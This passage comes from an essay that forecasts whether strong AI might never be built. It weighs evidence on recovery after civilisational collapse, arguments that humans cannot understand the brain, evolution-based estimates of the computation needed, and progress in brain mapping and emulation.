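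| 90% | 800 million | ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | worse damage, a more severe winter, perhaps biological weapons | fairly unlikely |

These judgements rest on how few people would need to survive. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000, and thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left.

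Small groups often die in unfamiliar places. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But one to two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves without modern industry.

The survivors would also be scattered. Suppose that 8 million people are left in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If they instead live in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing every group rises to 45%. But Rodriguez doesn't believe that such large groups would nearly always die out.

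Rodriguez acknowledges that this calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent. A long nuclear winter would affect all of them at once. If there were a 5% chance of a winter severe enough to kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. The calculation therefore makes extinction through a series of local failures look very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out extinction from a single cause that affects every group.

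### Starting again from farming or foraging

Florian Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024) estimates that going from foraging back to a modern industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate is the sum of the lengths of three stages.

| Stage | Typical length | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to early farming | 2,000 years | ancient population declines and the origins of farming in the Near East |
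| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | 23 regional histories in Seshat, a historical database |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | the share of workers in farming since 1300 |

The evidence for the first stage is the weakest. Jehn relies partly on radiocarbon dates, which indicate how many people lived in a region because larger populations leave more material behind. Most population declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. But a society that recovers from a decline may have farmed all along, so its recovery time isn't a good measure of how long foragers take to develop farming. Jehn also supports the figure with a review by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, which found that farming in the Near East took about 2,000 years to become established after the first attempts.

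For the second stage, Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer fitted S-shaped curves to measures of social complexity and found that growth typically lasted about 2,500 years. The last stage starts around 1500, when the share of people working on farms began to fall in the countries that industrialised first.

All these figures describe how long a transition takes once it has begun, in favourable conditions. Modern humans lived for about 200,000 years before any of them built a civilisation. If they couldn't do so until the climate stabilised at the end of the last ice age, survivors of a collapse might not face the same delay. But recovery could take far longer than 5,000 years if civilisation depended on a rare social innovation.

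The usual objection is that 5,000 years is too long, because survivors would have books, ruins and machines to copy and would not have to reinvent everything. They would also be unlikely to start from foraging while so many people still know how to farm. Skipping the first stage alone reduces Jehn's estimate to 3,000 years.

Books could save much more time, but only if people use them early or keep copying them. Rodriguez notes that the world has about 2.6 million libraries, and that about 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. That is long enough for the survivors' grandchildren to learn about germs and crop rotation, but not for a society that takes 2,500 years to need a textbook on electromagnetism.

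Surviving examples of a technology don't guarantee that people can recreate it. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon stood in Rome the whole time. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers and a small group produces few exceptional pupils. Knowledge of AI would be among the first to be lost, since most of it is stored digitally and storage devices decay faster than paper kept in a desert.

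### Rodriguez's estimate of recovery

Rodriguez's second study starts from the roughly 10,000 years between the beginnings of farming and the Industrial Revolution. If history were rerun, industry might appear sooner or later than it did, so Rodriguez models the wait as an exponential distribution. In the best case, where the first Industrial Revolution came at about the expected time, the average wait is 10,000 years. In the pessimistic case, where only a tenth of reruns would have industrialised as early as we did, the average is about 90,000 years.

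Rodriguez then estimates how much faster things would go the second time.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

The low figures multiply to 2.7 and the high ones to 90. Dividing the average waits by these numbers gives recovery times of about 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case.

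The estimate for institutions is the largest factor and has the least support. Rodriguez calls it very speculative, and without it the best-case range becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. The ranges also show only how the average recovery time might vary. If that average is 3,700 years, an exponential distribution gives a 5% chance that recovery takes more than 11,000 years.

Rodriguez also gives odds of between 97% and 99.99% that humanity would eventually recover. These figures come from comparing the recovery times with the rate at which natural disasters might wipe out humanity, which the long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests is below 1 in 870,000 a year. They are therefore the odds of surviving natural disasters for long enough to recover, assuming that survivors would eventually rebuild industry. The natural risk is also uncertain. If it were 1 in 14,000 a year, the highest rate that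 Rodriguez considers, the odds in the pessimistic case would fall to between 32% and 93%.

Rodriguez has since warned readers not to rely on the study. It is an unfinished draft, written between October 2019 and April 2020, which she published more than two years later because other researchers were already using it. By then she thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because climate change might become extreme enough to make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures would then take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's levels. She did not have time to write up most of her other reasons.

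### Whether industry would return at all

People who expect permanent stagnation often point to coal. Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to reach, and much of the world's easily reached coal is gone. One reader of Jehn's article argues that growth in fossil fuel use drove industrialisation more than invention did, so a society without that growth might never industrialise again.

Some easily mined coal remains, however. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, which Rodriguez says is twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could dig there without advanced equipment, although they would have to live nearby or find a way to move the coal. They could also burn charcoal, which is renewable and burns hotter than coal, but replacing coal on a national scale would require enormous forests. Water power would help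 generate electricity.

Phosphorus, an essential ingredient of fertiliser, is harder to replace than energy, because plants can't use anything else in its place and much of what farmers spread on their fields washes away. Rodriguez thinks there is enough to last for several centuries, and survivors could begin by using crushed bones as a source. Metals would probably be easier to get than they were the first time. People have already mined and refined vast amounts of iron, copper and aluminium, and survivors could melt down whatever hadn't rusted away or ended up under the sea.

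A different argument is that the Industrial Revolution was a lucky accident. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) discusses a talk in which the philosopher Karim Jebari pointed out that many societies developed farming independently, but only one developed industry. China and Bengal had most of the usual ingredients, including capital-intensive manufacturing, yet neither industrialised on its own.

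MichaelA replies that other societies never had time to industrialise independently. Independent inventions of farming were up to several thousand years apart, whereas British industry reached the rest of the world within decades. There would have been only one independent industrial revolution even if several other countries had been a century or two from starting their own. This answers the argument from counting well, but it doesn't explain why Song China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery by about 1100, failed to industrialise in the centuries before Britain did. Historians still disagree about whether Song China was unlucky or lacked something essential.

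The survivors' best advantage may be knowing that industry is possible. David Manheim, replying to MichaelA, argues that earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress in a given area was possible. Jehn gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have built long before they did. People who had seen a wrecked aeroplane, or read about one, would have a reason to keep experimenting that nobody in Song China had.

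Industry would probably return after one collapse, provided that the climate still allowed farming. Depleted resources would slow recovery but probably not prevent it, and the lucky-accident argument is weaker when people know what they are trying to rebuild. Jehn is less optimistic, and expects society to recover to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years but considers anything beyond that quite uncertain.

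### Collapsing more than once

A civilisation that recovers can collapse again, since it will regain nuclear weapons and biotechnology at about the same time as computers. A simple model follows each civilisation from the point where it can destroy itself. Let *s* be the chance that it builds strong AI first, *c* the chance that it collapses first, and *r* the chance that a collapsed civilisation gets back to the same point. Any remaining probability is for extinction. If these chances are the same every time, the chance *P* of ever building strong AI satisfies *P* = *s* + *c* × *r* × *P*, so:

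*P* = *s* / (1 − *c* × *r*)

If *s* is 50%, *c* is 48% and *r* is 90%, repeated attempts raise the total chance of success from 50% to 88%.

The chance of recovery would probably fall with each collapse, because each civilisation would use up more of the easily mined coal and phosphorus. If it were 90% after the first collapse, 60% after the second, 30% after the third and zero after that, the total would fall to 79%. Then the number of collapses would matter more than the time between them. A nuclear war that burned cities and scattered their metals would do more lasting harm than a pandemic that left them intact. Long gaps could even help, since forests would regrow and some carbon dioxide would leave the air.

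Exhausting the Earth's resources matters much less if collapse is rare. With *s* at 90%, *c* at 9% and the same falling chances of recovery, the total chance of reaching strong AI is 97.7%, compared with 97.9% if the chance of recovery stays at 90% every time. The hazard of about 0.05% a year estimated earlier implies that most civilisations like ours would reach strong AI without collapsing, unless developing it takes many centuries. Few would collapse more than once, so the chance of recovering from the first collapse matters far more than the chances of later recoveries.

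Repeated collapse also makes smaller setbacks slightly more serious. If the risk of collapse is 0.05% a year, a war over Taiwan that delayed strong AI by ten years would add about half a percentage point to the risk that civilisation collapses before strong AI arrives.

### When delay becomes never

Losing the chip factories would only delay strong AI. A collapse that left some regions with electricity and working industry would almost certainly only delay it too. For strong AI never to arrive, people would have to die out, lose the climate that farming needs, or lack enough cheap energy to restart industry. A collapse all the way to farming or foraging might lead to one of these perhaps 10% of the time. That figure is a judgement and could easily be 3% or 30%. The higher values are more likely if the disaster brings extreme warming.

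The distinction matters less for forecasts that stop at a fixed date. Suppose strong AI would have arrived in 2050, but civilisation collapses in 2040. If it takes fifty years to regain the technology of 2040, and research then continues at its old pace, strong AI arrives in 2100. If it takes 3,000 years, strong AI arrives around 5050, which is equivalent to never in a forecast that ends in 2150.

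## Judging the claim that humans cannot understand the brain

A civilisation that never collapses might still fail to build strong AI if the task is beyond human minds. The argument for this has three steps.

1. To build strong AI, people would have to understand how the brain produces intelligence.
2. Human minds cannot reach that understanding.
3. So humans will never build strong AI.

The conclusion follows if steps 1 and 2 are both true, but the argument fails if either is false. Step 1 is doubtful, because people might copy a brain in software, or build something quite unlike a brain, without knowing how brains work. People have defended step 2 in several quite different ways.

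Whether this claim matters for strong AI depends on what "understand" means. It could mean knowing how brain activity gives rise to experience, or what each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections does. An engineer who wants to build strong AI needs to know only how the brain reasons, learns and plans, in enough detail to make a machine that does these things equally well. That might be possible even if people can never explain experience or work out what every connection does.

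### Whether a brain can understand itself

The best-known version of the claim is a joke: if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by George Pugh, who credited his father Emerson and dated the remark to around 1938. (The elder Pugh was a physicist, according to Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes*. Other writers credit the biologist Lyall Watson.)

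Pugh's argument is that a simpler brain would be easier to understand, but its owner would also be less intelligent, and so still unable to understand it. This works only if a mind has to be more complex than whatever it understands. That would be true if understanding meant holding every detail in mind at once. A person who learned one of the brain's connections every second would need more than three million years to learn them all.

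But people usually understand things by ignoring most of the detail. A mechanic can understand an engine that contains far more atoms than the mechanic's brain has neurons. No general rule prevents a system from containing a description of itself, either. Some programs print their own code in full, and a computer with enough memory can simulate its own processor, only more slowly.

Pugh also considers only whether one brain can understand another, whereas many thousands of people study the brain using computers. At one byte each, the brain's 100 trillion connections would take up 100 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

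### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the claim a more serious basis in *Reflections on Language* (1975). He distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they will never solve. Human minds are a product of biology, so they presumably have limits, as the minds of rats and monkeys do.

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher McGinn gave a more exact definition of cognitive closure. He called a type of mind closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of it. Monkeys are closed to the property of being an electron, and armadillos to elementary arithmetic. This closure is relative, because other minds can understand both. A problem would be absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it.

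McGinn argues that humans cannot understand whatever property of the brain makes it conscious. People could look for this property through introspection, but that reveals only their experience and never how the brain produces it. They could also study the brain from outside, where they find an object in space with smaller objects and processes inside it. To explain what they observe, they extend familiar concepts, as they arrived at the concept of molecules by imagining ordinary objects on a much smaller scale. Concepts formed this way will explain other physical events, but McGinn thinks they will never get any closer to explaining experience. A larger brain wouldn't help our descendants if they still formed their concepts in the same ways.

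Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, called this thesis embarrassing. He accepted that some things might forever defy human understanding, but objected that McGinn had ruled out a science of consciousness without looking closely at the science. Our unaided brains probably couldn't grasp long division either, and we manage it because we can do part of the work with pencil and paper. Language is an even more powerful tool of the same kind.

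Dennett also thought the monkey was a bad example. A monkey understands neither the questions about electrons nor the answers, so nothing about electrons baffles it. People do understand the question of how brains produce minds. Dennett therefore asked for a clear example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer.

McGinn's paper gives two possible examples of minds that can appreciate a problem but can't follow its solution. Young children are often in this position, but they grow out of it. The other example is an imaginary mind that can form ideas only of things it has perceived, so a world made of atoms would permanently puzzle it. This example shows that a permanent limit on understanding is conceivable, but it gives no reason to think that humans have such a limit with regard to the brain.

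One of Dennett's arguments is unconvincing. He suggests that if people can understand every sentence of their language, they should be able to understand the sentences that state the solution. But a person can follow the grammar of every sentence in a physics textbook without understanding the physics, and the solution might be too long for anyone to read.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, more usefully distinguish being able to state, test and use a theory from finding it satisfying or being able to picture what it describes. People could do the first without ever doing the second. For example, Dennett quotes the physicist Richard Feynman as saying that nobody understands quantum mechanics, yet engineers use it to design computer chips. If the true theory of intelligence were equally hard to picture, it could be equally useful.

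### Consciousness and intelligent behaviour

Even if McGinn is right that people will never explain consciousness, step 2 does not follow, because his reasons do not apply to intelligent behaviour.

When a mathematician writes out a proof, neurons send signals to muscles, which move a pen. These are physical events, and McGinn holds that everything physical has a purely physical explanation. He also says that we don't need the concept of consciousness to explain what scientists observe in the brain. His whole difficulty is that physical concepts explain only physical things, which doesn't stop them from explaining how the brain produces a proof. The explanation could still be too complicated to find, but showing that would require a different argument.

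In a 1991 review of McGinn's book for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that cognitive scientists mostly explain rational thought as computation, which people understand, since they build computers. He thought these scientists had made remarkable progress on thinking by ignoring consciousness, and he doubted that any ability depends on consciousness as such. A theory of life has to explain how living things eat, heal and reproduce, but a theory of consciousness has no such list of abilities to explain, which is partly why nobody knows where to start. Intelligence is much more like life in this respect, because anyone can list what an intelligent machine would have to do.

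McGinn also thinks that a complete account of how thoughts can be about things would require an account of consciousness, because in his view what a visual experience represents is bound up with what it is like to have it. Fodor wasn't convinced, and wondered what a "complete" explanation would be. As with Searle's Chinese room, who is right hardly matters for forecasting, because a machine can plan a train journey well whether or not its internal states are about trains in the full sense.

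Chomsky's view is a more serious threat to strong AI than McGinn's, because Chomsky suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be a mystery to human investigators. McGinn mentions this suggestion in a footnote and considers consciousness far more mysterious. Chomsky may be right that nobody will ever explain why a person chose one remark over another, but an engineer only has to build a machine whose remarks are as sensible as the person's.

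### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that understanding the brain would take much longer than enthusiasts expected. They were disputing the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity", an explosion of machine intelligence, by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their argument that human-level AI needs the right software, which people could get by understanding the brain, duplicating a brain or creating an equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

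Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. The brain should be an extreme case. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for some particular job, whereas a computer consists of billions of identical transistors.

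Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, that the brain's design could not be that complicated, because it has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is 750 million bytes, and Kurzweil reckoned that removing the repetition would leave about 50 million bytes, smaller than many ordinary computer programs. He concluded that the brain must use the same few designs repeatedly.

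Kurzweil's argument from the genome is a good answer to the idea that every circuit has its own separate design, but it answers the complexity brake poorly, because a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. A few lines of code can start a calculation whose outcome nobody can predict without running it. The genome is also only part of the recipe. It produces a brain with the help of a living cell, protein chemistry and years of experience, all of which Kurzweil's count leaves out.

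The brake is still a bad argument for step 2, because it only slows progress. Suppose that explaining the brain takes five levels of theory, and that each takes twice as long as the one before, starting with ten years. The whole job then takes 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = 310 years. Kurzweil's forecast would be wrong, but understanding the brain would still be possible. Allen and Greaves didn't claim otherwise, and they allowed for rare insights that speed everything up. Even the claim about 2045 is hard to assess. AI Impacts points out that slow progress and a long way to go don't rule out a particular date unless someone can measure both.

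### Whether mathematics can model a brain

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the much bolder claim that, just as physics rules out a perpetual motion machine, mathematics rules out a machine with human intelligence. They argue that the only way to build such a machine is to emulate the human nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. The nervous system is a complex system, and they argue that nobody can build such models of complex systems.

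In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) explain what makes a system complex by contrasting it with what they call a logic system, such as a steam engine.

| | Logic system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|
| Variables that describe it | fixed | can appear and disappear, as when a child learns to swim |
| Long-run behaviour | ergodic: it spends time in each region of its possible states in proportion to the region's size | erratic: however long anyone watches children in a playground, no law emerges |
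| Surroundings | its parts interact in the same way anywhere suitable | its parts change how they interact when the surroundings change |

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no equation stays accurate for a complex system, because an equation needs a fixed set of variables. They say statistical methods such as machine learning don't help, because these methods need representative samples and no sample of an erratic process is representative. They conclude that people cannot engineer even the intelligence of a bee.

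Landgrebe and Smith used this argument to predict that recorded conversations would never be adequate for training a machine to converse, because conversations are produced by complex systems. They thought no machine could respond as spontaneously as a person over a long period. Companies have since trained models on enormous amounts of recorded language, and by late 2026 these models could hold long conversations and complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks. The models still make mistakes that no person would make, as Landgrebe and Smith expected. But if the mathematics ruled out learning from such data, the models should have been far worse than they are.

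The computer scientist Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that "cannot" might mean that no currently known mathematics can model a complex system, or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim but offer evidence only for the weaker one. As an example of what they mean by impossibility, they cite the proof, based on Alan Turing's work, that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. They have no comparable proof of their own and appeal instead to the opinions of physicists such as Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport adds that a textbook on complex systems they cite as an authority describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

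Rapaport also questions whether a model of intelligence must be perfect. People get by with a very incomplete picture of the world, and they make mistakes such as misunderstanding puns and crashing cars. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that even a good approximation will fail because its errors grow exponentially. They may be right about the errors. If the error in a model of someone's brain doubled every tenth of a second, a model a thousand times more accurate would stay accurate for only one more second. Nobody could use it to predict what that person will say next week. But two perfect copies of the same brain would also drift apart if one of them heard a door slam, and both would still be intelligent. An engineer needs a model that behaves as some intelligent person might, which is much easier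 than reproducing one individual's exact behaviour.

### Understanding that no single person has

A common reply to all these arguments is that no individual has to understand the brain. Nobody knows everything that goes into a modern computer, from the chemistry of etching chips to the operating system, but large teams build them. Instruments and programs can also do more of the work.

This answers Pugh well, because his worry is about capacity, and ten thousand people with computers have far more capacity than one person. It is much less effective against McGinn, because if human minds lack the type of concept a solution needs, adding more minds won't supply it.

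Dividing up the work also requires a system that can be studied in parts. Engineers design computers so that a programmer can ignore the chemistry. The brain did not evolve to be easy to study, and its parts may depend on one another so heavily that specialists cannot combine what they know. This is probably the strongest argument for step 2, but it depends on how brains happen to be organised, and nobody has shown that their parts are that interdependent.

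Computers can sometimes solve problems whose solutions are too long for people to follow. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² are all the same colour. The answer is no, because it is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes, so nobody will ever read it, though other programs can check it. This may be the nearest thing to the example that Dennett asked for, since a schoolchild could follow the question but nobody can take in the proof. People still know the answer, and knowing the answer is often enough to build something.

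### A microprocessor, a fly, a mouse and a worm

Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without explaining how it thinks, and some people take this as evidence for step 2. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the field's methods might be to blame. They applied standard techniques from brain research to a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

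Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's transistors in turn to see what stopped working, as neuroscientists do with brain lesions. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, about as many stopped all three games, and the rest stopped only one or two. A careless researcher might have concluded that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*, but each does a small, general job that only some of the games need. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen, though this didn't reveal how the chip produced the picture. Even with the complete wiring diagram and recordings of every transistor at every moment, the techniques didn't uncover how the chip processes information.

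Humans designed the chip, so it is not beyond human understanding, and failure with these techniques is therefore weak evidence of any limit on the mind. But the study also suggests that collecting enough data will not automatically bring understanding. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts that Allen and Greaves had already made this point, arguing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight without knowledge of how everything works together.

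Neuroscientists now have much more data of this kind. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

The fly maps have already helped to explain some behaviour. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the known connections of the fly's visual system. They didn't know how strongly each neuron responded to its inputs, so they had a computer adjust those values until the network could detect motion. The activity of the network's neurons then matched what 26 earlier studies had found in real flies. To get this result, the researchers needed both the wiring and a guess about what the circuit was for.

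The fly's sense of direction is an even clearer success. In the 1990s theorists proposed that an animal could keep track of its heading with a ring of neurons, in which a patch of activity moves round as the animal turns. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman watched this happen in a fly's brain, in a structure that is itself shaped like a ring. Wiring maps later revealed the kind of connections the theory needed. Theorists had the right concept before anyone had seen the mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that how brains work lies entirely outside human concepts.

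Results from mice are more ambiguous. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, containing around 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. This is only about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain. The researchers had also recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. An AI model trained on recordings like these could predict how neurons would respond to videos that were not in its training data. But the model is itself a large neural network, so being able to run it doesn't mean understanding how the cortex works.

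Pessimists can point to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and forty years later they still lack a complete account of how its nervous system controls its behaviour. They do not know the strength of most of its connections, or in many cases whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. They have measured the electrical properties of only some of the neurons. Many signals also travel outside the wiring, as chemicals that drift from one neuron to another. When Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, they found that the wiring diagram predicted the responses poorly. Hunger, sleep and learning also change how the circuits behave.

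The worm is good evidence that understanding even a tiny brain takes a long time, but it isn't good evidence that humans can't do it. Better instruments could measure everything on the list of missing facts, and nobody studying the worm has run into a question whose answer seems to need a concept that people cannot form.

### How likely permanent failure is

None of these arguments establishes step 2. McGinn's is about consciousness, Allen and Greaves's is about speed, and Landgrebe and Smith's would at most rule out exact prediction. Only Chomsky suggests a permanent limit on understanding intelligent behaviour, and that limit is only a possibility. A forecaster still shouldn't give it a probability of zero, because a mind that lacked an essential concept might not notice the gap, and success in understanding a fly's compass may not carry over to human reasoning.

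There seems to be roughly a 5% chance that people, with all their instruments and programs, could never understand the brain well enough to build a machine with its abilities. This is a judgement, and 1% or 15% would also be defensible. The chance that they won't understand it that well by 2050 is far higher, probably well over half, given how much is still unknown about a worm's nervous system. But the three-step argument depends on their never understanding it, so it can add at most about five percentage points to the probability that strong AI never arrives, and that much only if step 1 is certainly true.

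## Judging whether strong AI requires understanding the brain

Step 1 of the argument, that building strong AI requires understanding the brain, is false if even one workable method doesn't require that understanding. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. People might also copy a brain without knowing why it works, and they already train neural networks to do things nobody knows how to program.

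### Repeating what evolution did

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines David Chalmers's argument that because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument by comparing AI with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly before any person managed it.

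Evolution does show that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it. But people can't wait a billion years, so they would need a blind search they could afford. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost of repeating evolution on a computer. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about 10^25 and imagined squeezing a billion years of evolution into one year. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of activity, so the computer would need:

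10^25 neurons × 10^9 times normal speed × 10^3 operations = 10^37 operations per second

Their full range runs from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the model is. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 17 million H100s, could perform roughly 10^22.

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection goes into things like immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they saw no good way to narrow that range. That makes rerunning evolution an unreliable plan, but evolution's success might still be a sign that a better search could find intelligence fairly easily.

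### Whether evolution was lucky

Evolution's success on Earth may be a poor guide to how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000, every intelligent species finds itself on a planet where evolution succeeded, because there is nobody on the other planets to notice the failure. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

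How much it weakens Chalmers's argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, and you then learn that your room is among the first ten.

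| Rule | Before you learn your room | After you learn your room |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling: reason as if you were a random pick from the people who exist | heads and tails equally likely | heads 100 times as likely |
| Self-indication: also favour theories on which more people exist | tails 100 times as likely | heads and tails equally likely |

Under the self-indication rule, the selection effect hardly matters. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so the rule favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000. Even biological evidence favouring the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. But anyone who applies the rule, and initially gives any chance to the idea that infinitely many observers like them exist, must become certain that it is true. A forecaster shouldn't rely heavily on a rule that settles questions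 about the universe on so little evidence.

Under the self-sampling rule, the mere existence of human intelligence is no evidence of how hard it was to evolve, because observers will always find that every innovation they needed evolved at least once. Repeated evolution is evidence that an innovation wasn't extremely hard, because observers only needed it to evolve once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. So once nervous systems existed, evolving these abilities probably didn't take extraordinary luck. Nervous systems themselves may have taken such luck, since all these animals inherited them from the same ancestor.

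The timing of evolution provides another clue. An evolutionary step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks that a person has one hour to open by trial and error. We hear only about the people who open every lock. For them, the hard locks all take about the same time, whether they would normally take ten hours or a million years, and the time left at the end is about as long as the time between opening one hard lock and the next.

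Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. If there were *n* hard steps, the chance that intelligence would appear this early, given that it appeared at all, is roughly:

(4.5 / 5.6)^*n*

That probability is about a fifth for seven hard steps and 1% for twenty, so evolution can't have depended on hundreds of such improbable steps. The hard steps should also be spread over billions of years, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

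However, a single lucky step could make human intelligence extremely rare. If that step gave humans language or abstract reasoning, the intelligence of octopuses doesn't show that human-level intelligence evolves easily. Trained AI models are better evidence on this point than the fossil record, because they have acquired a good deal of both abilities without a billion years of luck. Shulman and Bostrom, writing before such models existed, concluded that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution, but not severely.

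### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means copying a brain's structure and activity in software closely enough to reproduce what it does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which matches only outward behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't.

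Emulating a brain involves three kinds of work:

1. **Scanning.** Researchers record the activity of neurons while the animal is alive. After its death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
2. **Mapping.** Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its connections. People then correct the places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one.
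3. **Simulating.** Programmers give each neuron and connection equations, adjust these until the model's activity matches the recordings, and attach the model to a virtual body to see how it behaves.

Copying a brain doesn't require a theory of how it reasons, but it does require knowing which details to copy. Neuroscientists are not yet sure which ones matter. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this as a central unresolved question, because hormones, non-neural cells and particular proteins might all affect how a brain works. But researchers could answer it by trial and error with the brains of small animals, adding details to a copy until it behaves like the original.

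The progress so far is almost entirely in small animals. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion piece by Schons, one of those colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 50% | complete |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 80% | imaged, corrections under way |
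| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 1% | complete |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 2% | 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | almost none | under 0.0001% of the brain |

The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to around $100 for recent zebrafish. Schons puts mouse neurons at more than $1,000 each because they are larger and more tangled. At $1,000 per neuron, a human map would cost $86 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, also by Schons, argues that recent advances in tissue expansion, coloured protein labels and automatic tracing make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though nobody has yet done it for anything close to that price. At the same cost per neuron, about $1.40, a human map would cost around $120 billion.

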